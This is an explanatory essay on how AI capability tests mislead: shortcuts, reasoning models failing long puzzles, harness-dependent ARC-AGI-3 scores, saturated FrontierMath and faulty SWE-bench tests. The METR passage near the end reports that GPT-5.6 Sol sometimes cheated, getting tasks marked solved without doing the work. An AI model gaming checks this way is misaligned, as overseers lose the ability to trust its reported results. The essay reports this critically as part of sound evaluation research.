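Discarding answers can hide a low overall success rate. Suppose a model answers 100 sums, only 30 of its answers pass the check, and 27 of those are right. Its success rate is 90% by this method but could be as low as 27% overall. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when few answers remain, and warn against claims about abilities that a model attempts only on a narrow range of questions. The definition also requires only "some" conditions, and nobody can test them all, so no list of failures can strictly refute a claim that a model is capable.

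### When an excuse is legitimate

The obvious objection to this approach is that a model's defender can keep explaining away its failures. If the model fails a grammar question, the defender can blame the wording. If it fails again with new wording, she can blame the lack of examples, then the length of the answer, then interference that nobody can see.

A researcher can test each excuse for a failure as a separate hypothesis. She names the extra demand before running the test, varies it while keeping the rest of the task the same, and checks whether the score changes. The demand must also be separate from the ability in question. If the claim was that a model can add numbers of any size, the size of the numbers doesn't excuse its failure to add large ones.

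Researchers can name the demand after the original failure, as long as they do so before testing it. Lampinen suspected that missing instructions were to blame only after others had reported that models did worse than people, but he then ran a new experiment that could have proved him wrong.

Varying one demand at a time is harder. Replacing a grammar question with a comparison of probabilities removes the question, the two-way choice of digits and any preference for "1" all at once. To check whether the format is the problem, a researcher could keep it and ask something trivial, such as which sentence contains the word "chair". A model that fails this control has trouble with the format, so its grammar score is little evidence of what it knows about grammar. If it passes the control but still fails on grammar, the format is a much less likely explanation.

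The defender should drop the excuse if removing the demand makes no difference on a test with room for improvement. She can then suggest another excuse, but she has to test that one too.

### Right for the wrong reason

As with the toddlers and the missing apple, a higher score after a change of format may come from a shortcut. The choice between two prices made a shortcut available to the small models.

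Harding and Sharadin describe the well-known case of BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that simple rules could explain much of its success, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. That rule usually works, but it gives the wrong answer when asked whether "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer". BERT's performance dropped on sentences written to make the rules fail.

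Even when a test compares probabilities, a model can take shortcuts. It can often get the form of a word right by matching it to the nearest noun. Millière describes a 2022 study of GPT-2 and words like "himself". GPT-2 scored at the ceiling on sentences like "The girls persuaded the boy to behave himself", where the nearest noun is the right one, but did no better than chance on sentences like "The boy promised the girls to behave himself", where it is the wrong one. If the test had included only sentences like the first, GPT-2 would have appeared to have perfect mastery.

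Memorised answers cause the same error. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, also warns of "approximate retrieval", in which a model that hasn't seen the exact question pieces together an answer from similar ones in its training data.

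A model without the ability could then easily pass, so a pass is weak evidence of the ability, as it was for the elephants with the transparent box.

Some critics go further and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. They can cite Go programs that seemed to have mastered the game until opponents beat them with odd strategies. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues against this rule. When the rule is stated in terms of probabilities, it absurdly implies that failing a task can be evidence for the feature that is supposed to make the ability possible. The Go case doesn't support the rule either, since it was the programs' behaviour in new games that exposed their weakness.

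Someone who attributes a model's success to a shortcut is proposing a hypothesis, and should meet the same standard as someone who excuses a failure. They should say what the shortcut is, write questions on which it gives the wrong answer, and show that the model's score falls on them.

A tester also has to avoid adding a new demand, and researchers have disagreed over whether one version of a letter puzzle did so. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies of this kind. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet so that a model could no longer rely on the familiar order, and scores fell. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along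 an unfamiliar list, which is easy for a person who can see the list but hard for a language model without a tool such as a program it can run.

Millière and Rathkopf think trouble with counting could explain the fall. To check, a researcher could show a model the shuffled alphabet and ask only which letter comes two places after a given one. If it couldn't answer, its failure on the shuffled analogies would be weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. She could then let it use a counting tool on the full puzzles. If it counted correctly and still got the analogies wrong, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be the better one.

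## Reasoning models that fail long puzzles

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that this reasoning helps only up to a point. They gave leading reasoning models increasingly large puzzles, and beyond a certain size the models solved almost none. A critic replied the same month that the test was mostly at fault.

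### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make bigger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue counters on a line by sliding and jumping them | (n + 1)² − 1 |
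| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's main models with and without reasoning, plus OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

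On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. In River Crossing, it mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, then shorter reasoning as their accuracy approached zero, even though they were mostly far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues see this decline as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale. It could also reflect a tendency to keep answers short, which different training might change.

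### Counting the moves

To move ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination and then moves the nine onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move. The table uses this estimate, and its last two columns give the chance of a list with no mistakes if the model has a 99% or 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

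| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0 | About 0 |

A full list of moves for fifteen discs takes five times the 64,000 tokens allowed, so no model could have written one. A list for twelve discs fits if the model's reasoning uses no more than about 23,000 tokens.

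The last two columns show that accuracy can collapse without any sudden loss of ability. A model that has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve most eight-disc puzzles and almost no twelve-disc ones. Marking the whole list wrong for one mistake produces a floor effect, because a model that makes one mistake in 1,023 moves scores the same as one that makes five hundred.

A constant rate of mistakes doesn't fit the results. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake often came around move 100, which suggests it got about 1% of moves wrong. At that rate it would have solved the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, but its accuracy was nearly perfect. With twelve discs, the first mistake came earlier, before move 50.

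The early mistake with twelve discs is odd because the shortest solution begins with the entire solution for ten. If the model was following that solution, it went wrong on moves it had got right in the smaller puzzle. Those moves were no harder than before, so something about the size of the whole task must have made its answers worse.

### Was the answer too long?

Lawsen, who says the language model Claude Opus wrote most of his reply, attributed the failures to the models' output limit. An early draft assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves at every step. It would then reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and his corrected calculation puts the limit at twelve or thirteen discs. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve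 discs.

The corrected limit can't explain failures at eight discs, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Later in the year, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and also judged that token limits were not the main problem.

Lawsen now argues that models cut their answers short before they have to. He quotes one that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it did list would have been correct.

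Having to give a long answer could still have affected the early moves. One way to check is to ask for only a few moves at a time, as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini the current position, asked for the next few moves, and then repeated the request from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs.

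This is the best evidence that answer length alone did not cause the failures, though it comes from one model and ten attempts at each size. The model still had to get every stage right, so small mistakes could add up. It also had to pick up the puzzle from the middle, which may be harder than continuing a pattern from the start.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair began to struggle at four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. A four-disc puzzle can be solved in only 15 moves, so taking turns seems to have made the task harder.

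### Writing the program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. They did so with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens, though he says he ran too few trials for a firm result. He concludes that the models understood the solution and that the original test had measured their ability to write out every move.

Shojaee and colleagues object to letting a model solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the model may well have seen the program many times in training. They compare using tools to taking an integration exam with software that gives the answer instantly. They wanted to find out whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

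In one experiment, "The Illusion of Thinking" included the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the failures weren't caused by not knowing the method. Together with Lawsen's result, this suggests that the models could state the procedure but not follow it reliably for hundreds of steps, much as people who know how to do long multiplication often make mistakes when carrying it out.

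Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with Checker Jumping and take it as a sign of a general weakness in following instructions. But the method they gave the model for that puzzle was to try every possible move and back out of dead ends. This does little more than restate the rules, so there is no reason to expect it to help much.

The Hanoi method is a complete procedure, but it requires the model to keep its place in many layers of instructions. In an easier method, the player alternates between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move that leaves that disc in place. If models failed just as early with this method, that would be stronger evidence that they have trouble tracking the discs.

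A program would be better evidence of understanding if the puzzle were less familiar. A tester could start the discs in a random legal arrangement, or add a rule that no textbook uses, then ask for a program that solves this version.

### Puzzles with no solution

The first version of the River Crossing test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution. The program marked every answer to them wrong, and would have done so even if a model had correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible.

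An impossible question gives no evidence about ability, because every model will fail it, however capable. Faulty questions have also distorted scores on widely used coding tests.

Shojaee and colleagues now report only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say that larger numbers change the structure of the puzzle; in fact, they make it unsolvable. They are right that their main result for River Crossing still holds, because the models had already failed at the solvable puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat.

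Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

Solving the puzzle with a hundred pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because if the boat holds four, the solution only requires repeating one pattern. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings. The result does show that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so the number of moves alone doesn't explain the failures in the Tower of Hanoi.

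Lawsen also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a short River Crossing puzzle can require a search through many dead ends. He adds that the instructions for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid solution, although the marking program also accepted longer ones.

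The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, that several leading models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, well-known procedure in writing, even when the answer fitted easily within the limit. It doesn't show that reasoning models in general collapse once a puzzle passes a certain size, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on some large River Crossing puzzles than on small ones. It also doesn't show whether or where a model from late 2026 would fail.

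### Naming the colour of the ink

In the Stroop test, which dates from the 1930s, a person sees names of colours printed in coloured ink and has to name the colour of the ink. If the word BLUE is printed in red, she must say "red" and resist reading the word. People are slower when the word and the ink don't match, but they can stay accurate through a long list.

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) first reported that language models fail this test as the lists get longer. *PNAS Nexus* published the full study in 2026. The main experiments gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures containing 1 to 40 words.

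GPT-4o got 91% of mismatched words right in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When matching and mismatched words were in the same list, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives figures of 1% and 10% for forty words, which probably come from these mixed lists.

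The other conditions help to show what went wrong.

| Task with a long list | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the words | Read, ignoring the ink | Nearly perfect |
| Name the ink of strings of Xs | Name colours, with nothing to read | Nearly perfect |
| Name the ink of matching words | Either read or name colours | Excellent |
| Name the ink of mismatched words | Name colours without reading | Close to total collapse |

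The strings of Xs are a good positive control because they show that the models could see the colours, keep their place and write out forty answers. heise's *Stroop effect* adds that each string had as many Xs as the colour word had letters, so the pictures were about as crowded as the ones with words. The matching words are much less informative, because a model that ignored the instructions and read the words would get full marks.

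So the models failed only when the list was long and the words conflicted with the ink colours. GPT-4o usually handled the conflict in lists of five. A score near zero is also lower than random guessing among a few colours would give, so something was drawing the models to a particular wrong answer, as with the three-year-olds who name the drawer. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words.

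Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, lack what psychologists call executive control. In people, this control can strengthen when an automatic response keeps interfering. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the instruction has less influence as the answer gets longer.

A tester could separate the two explanations by showing all forty words and asking for the ink colour of just one, or by repeating the instruction after every five answers. If accuracy returned to about 91%, the model could name the ink colour despite the conflicting word but was losing track of the instruction. If accuracy stayed low, the many competing words would be the more likely cause.

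Neither result would show that the design of transformers is to blame. Showing that would require comparing transformers with a different type of network trained on the same material. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though he regards this as practice at one task rather than general control.

Some of the models could also write and run code, and those that did tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel counts this as cheating, like blurring your vision so that you can't read the words. He is right if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses a habit, but the method doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know the colours of forty words.

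TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* objects that the main experiments used outdated models. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but those models came out in 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations.

### Two scores for one model

A model's score can depend as much on its harness as on the questions. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, manages its memory and passes on its actions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation.

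ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still lose marks for taking too many actions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, a step called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six reasoning settings.

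| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap within each row is just as striking. The better results were also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

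OpenAI had argued against the generic harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to figure out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

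OpenAI's view is that working without this memory was an irrelevant demand. Its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. The comparison with people also supports this view, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The retained reasoning contains only what the model had already worked out, so it can't reveal the rules of a game.

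ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general, human-like intelligence should succeed with it. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning an unfamiliar game. A person who kept forgetting the rules because of bad notes would seem less able than one who took good notes.

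TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. It points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Many reports, including TNW's own, had also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

TNW's headline is overstated, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features when it scored 38.3%. Sol's score comes from the public games, while Astra's come from a set that ARC Prize mostly keeps private, so the two models' scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is too large for the harness alone to explain, and Astra scored 62.7% even without the extra features.

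The bottom row of the table is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. If "none" really turns off private reasoning, the harness has little to preserve, yet the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may account for much of that rise. It also looks more like help with the task than keeping the model's earlier reasoning does, because something has to decide which parts of the history to keep.

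Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports separate scores for retained working and compaction. A fair test would run the same model on the same games with both features, with neither, and with each one alone. If retained working produced most of the gain, that would strengthen the view that the old harness had imposed an irrelevant demand. If compaction produced most of it, the next step would be to check what compaction keeps, and whether the model could write equally good notes when asked.

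Some harnesses clearly supply more than memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one that let it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that another harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, so the result would need independent confirmation.

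ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do in a product, but all six reasoning settings fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, so close to the ceiling that they are hard to tell apart. With the Standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, though some of that spread may reflect how well the model takes notes.

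## AI benchmarks that are too hard and then too easy

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. The tasks stay the same while the systems improve, so the best models can come to solve almost all of a benchmark that nearly every model once failed. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, went from nearly unsolved to almost completely solved in 14 months.

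Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the first 300 FrontierMath problems in November 2024 because older maths tests no longer separated the leading models. These problems, now called Tiers 1 to 3, ranged from hard undergraduate questions to research questions a doctoral student might explore, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added the 50 harder problems of Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Each author did several weeks of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

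In FrontierMath Tier 4, a model can reason at length and run code before submitting an answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. Two of the 50 problems are public, so the original scores come from the other 48. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. That left 41 private problems.

| Model | Problem set | Score | Problems solved |
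|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | Original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Wolf (2025) gives the starting figure in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, while QbitAI puts it at about 5%. Astra's score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

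### Three problems at the bottom, four at the top

When Tier 4 appeared, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%. They may have differed a great deal in mathematical ability, but the test was too hard to show it. Even o4-mini's lead over them was weak evidence of greater ability, because if there are three problems that only one of two equally able models solves, the same model will solve all three a quarter of the time.

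GPT-5 Pro's record later in 2025 was no more reliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a lead that was not statistically significant. Epoch also ran GPT-5 Pro twice, once through its website and once with the usual test software. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

Models' scores spread out more in the middle of the scale. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Gemini 3 Pro had solved nine. But with only 48 problems, two equally able models could differ by six or more by chance up to about 20% of the time.

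Astra solved four more problems than Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 also missed the one that Astra missed, the two models' results differed on only four problems. With two equally able models, one would solve all four that the other missed about one time in eight. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which solved 30, is much harder to attribute to luck. The test could still separate Astra from a clearly weaker model, but it could no longer rank the best models or show how much further Astra's ability extended.

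Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated on 12 September 2026, when Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Saturated here means that some model has solved each problem at least once, which is a much easier standard than one model solving every problem in a single run. In October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of problems, while all runs together had solved 57%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The combined figure is a better guide to what the next models may manage, but users can expect current models to perform closer to the single-run figure.

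OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems in Tier 4, so its models could have had an unfair advantage. A model trained on those 28 should do better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The two groups may not be equally hard, but the result gives no sign that the model was trained on the 28 problems.

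### Ten steps, one mark

Marking a whole answer wrong for one mistake can hide progress, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model has a chance p of getting each of ten steps right, its chance of solving the whole problem is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right out of 10, on average | Whole problem right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
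| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 0 to 0.5 has learned a lot, but it will almost certainly still score zero on a test of 48 multi-step problems. When its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it solves about five problems, and at 0.95 it solves another 24. Progress seems to speed up sharply, although each gain in per-step accuracy is smaller than the last.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed many tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, a developer might get no warning from its smaller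 models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When only a completely correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted how many digits would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

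"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that a score can jump without a jump in whatever produces the answers, and that a finer measure can sometimes give advance warning. The title overstates the case, because the sudden improvement is real for a person who needs the sum of two numbers and can't use an answer with three of its four digits correct.

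Some jumps in performance remain even with finer scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then began to rise, even with continuous scores. Partial credit can't reveal partial ability if a model has none, or if the scoring gives credit for the wrong parts.

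Researchers have found other ways to measure ability below a test's floor. One is to let a small model try many times, because a success rate of one in a thousand will usually not show up in 48 attempts but can be measured in 100,000. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead gave models extra training on the task. The jump in performance then appeared in weaker models, and in some cases the researchers could predict when it would happen in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. However, this method requires suitable training examples, and the extra training might teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

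A score near zero is therefore a poor guide to how far a model is from success. Epoch's website once suggested that AI systems might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, according to QbitAI. If a typical problem took ten equally hard steps, o4-mini's score of 6.3% would mean it already got each step right about 76% of the time. Astra's score would mean it did so 99.8% of the time. That is still a hundredfold fall in mistakes per step, so the progress isn't just an effect of the scoring rule, though the rule does explain why so little of the earlier progress was visible.

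### Broken questions and false ceilings

A test can also have a false ceiling, where a model scores below 100% because the remaining questions are faulty, like the River Crossing puzzles with no solution.

FrontierMath had this problem for most of its history. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its marking program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that the wording of another was wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that had solved the wrongly marked problem without getting credit. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. The June release addressed errors in 42% of problems.

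These corrections could account for up to 24 percentage points of the rise in the table between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. If all 19 of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch corrected or removed were among the 48 it scored, and no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score was 29 out of 48, or 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be 62% of the 29 sound problems, so it might have scored about 62% on the corrected set instead of 38%. This is an upper estimate, because some of the errors may have been harmless.

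In November 2025, Epoch had also raised the token limit per problem tenfold, because more and more models were running out. Some earlier failures may therefore reflect the token limit rather than the difficulty of the mathematics, although Epoch reran only a selection of recent models.

SWE-bench Verified had a false ceiling of the same kind. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. For a long time the benchmark was the standard measure of how well models program.

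In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular implementation that the problem description didn't specify, and others checked for features it didn't include. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

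We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked at problems that models had failed, where faulty tests would be more common. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the test. A model that solved every problem correctly but never happened to satisfy a faulty test would score only about 84%. The best models levelled off at around 80%, close to this ceiling, and anyone who saw that could easily have concluded that they were reaching the limit of their ability.

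OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Scores well above 84% could therefore reflect memorisation as well as ability. Memorised answers raise the score and faulty tests lower it, and nobody can tell how far these errors cancel out without checking individual problems.

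OpenAI's Astra results suggest that writing new questions can partly remedy a ceiling effect. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had learned about these flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 5.5%. The fall alone doesn't show that the models had memorised anything, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit.

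### A test that ran out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

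This scale has no maximum score, but it still has a ceiling because only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take a person 16 hours or longer. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could report only a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR says any estimate above that is unreliable with these tasks.

Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 50% of 16-hour tasks, while one with a 64-hour horizon would solve 80%. If each model tried five such tasks once, they would average 2.5 and 4 successes. The first model would get four or more right about 19% of the time, and the second would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. A fourfold difference in horizon could easily go undetected, or appear where there is none. Repeating the attempts would reduce the effect of luck on each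 task, but five tasks would still be a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of long tasks.

Time horizon estimates become fragile near a test's ceiling, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The model sometimes cheated, getting a task marked as solved without doing the work as intended. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap was so large because those attempts determined whether the model's success curve dropped within the range of the tasks or far beyond it, where METR had no data. In the middle of a test, reclassifying a few attempts would shift the estimate only slightly.

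Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. METR would need to block the cheating and rerun the tasks, and it would still need more long tasks. These are expensive to make because someone has to hire skilled people for days at a time to measure how long the tasks take.

### Adding a harder tier

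The usual response to a ceiling is a harder test. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes how quickly AI developers have needed new ones. Five years ago, an OpenAI model got 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems, while a group of children aged 9 to 12 got 60%. By 2023 the company's best model solved them easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the maths part of the SAT, the test that American talent searches give to able twelve-year-olds.

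FrontierMath also kept its easier tiers, which in July 2025 could still separate some models that all scored zero on Tier 4. But the tiers reflect how hard people expect the problems to be. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fit that expectation, at 38% on the easier tiers and 19% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With 41 problems, the Tier 4 score has a standard error of about 5 points, so those problems may still be somewhat harder for the model, but they clearly no longer extend the scale much.

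Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* introduces a set that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. A model has to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

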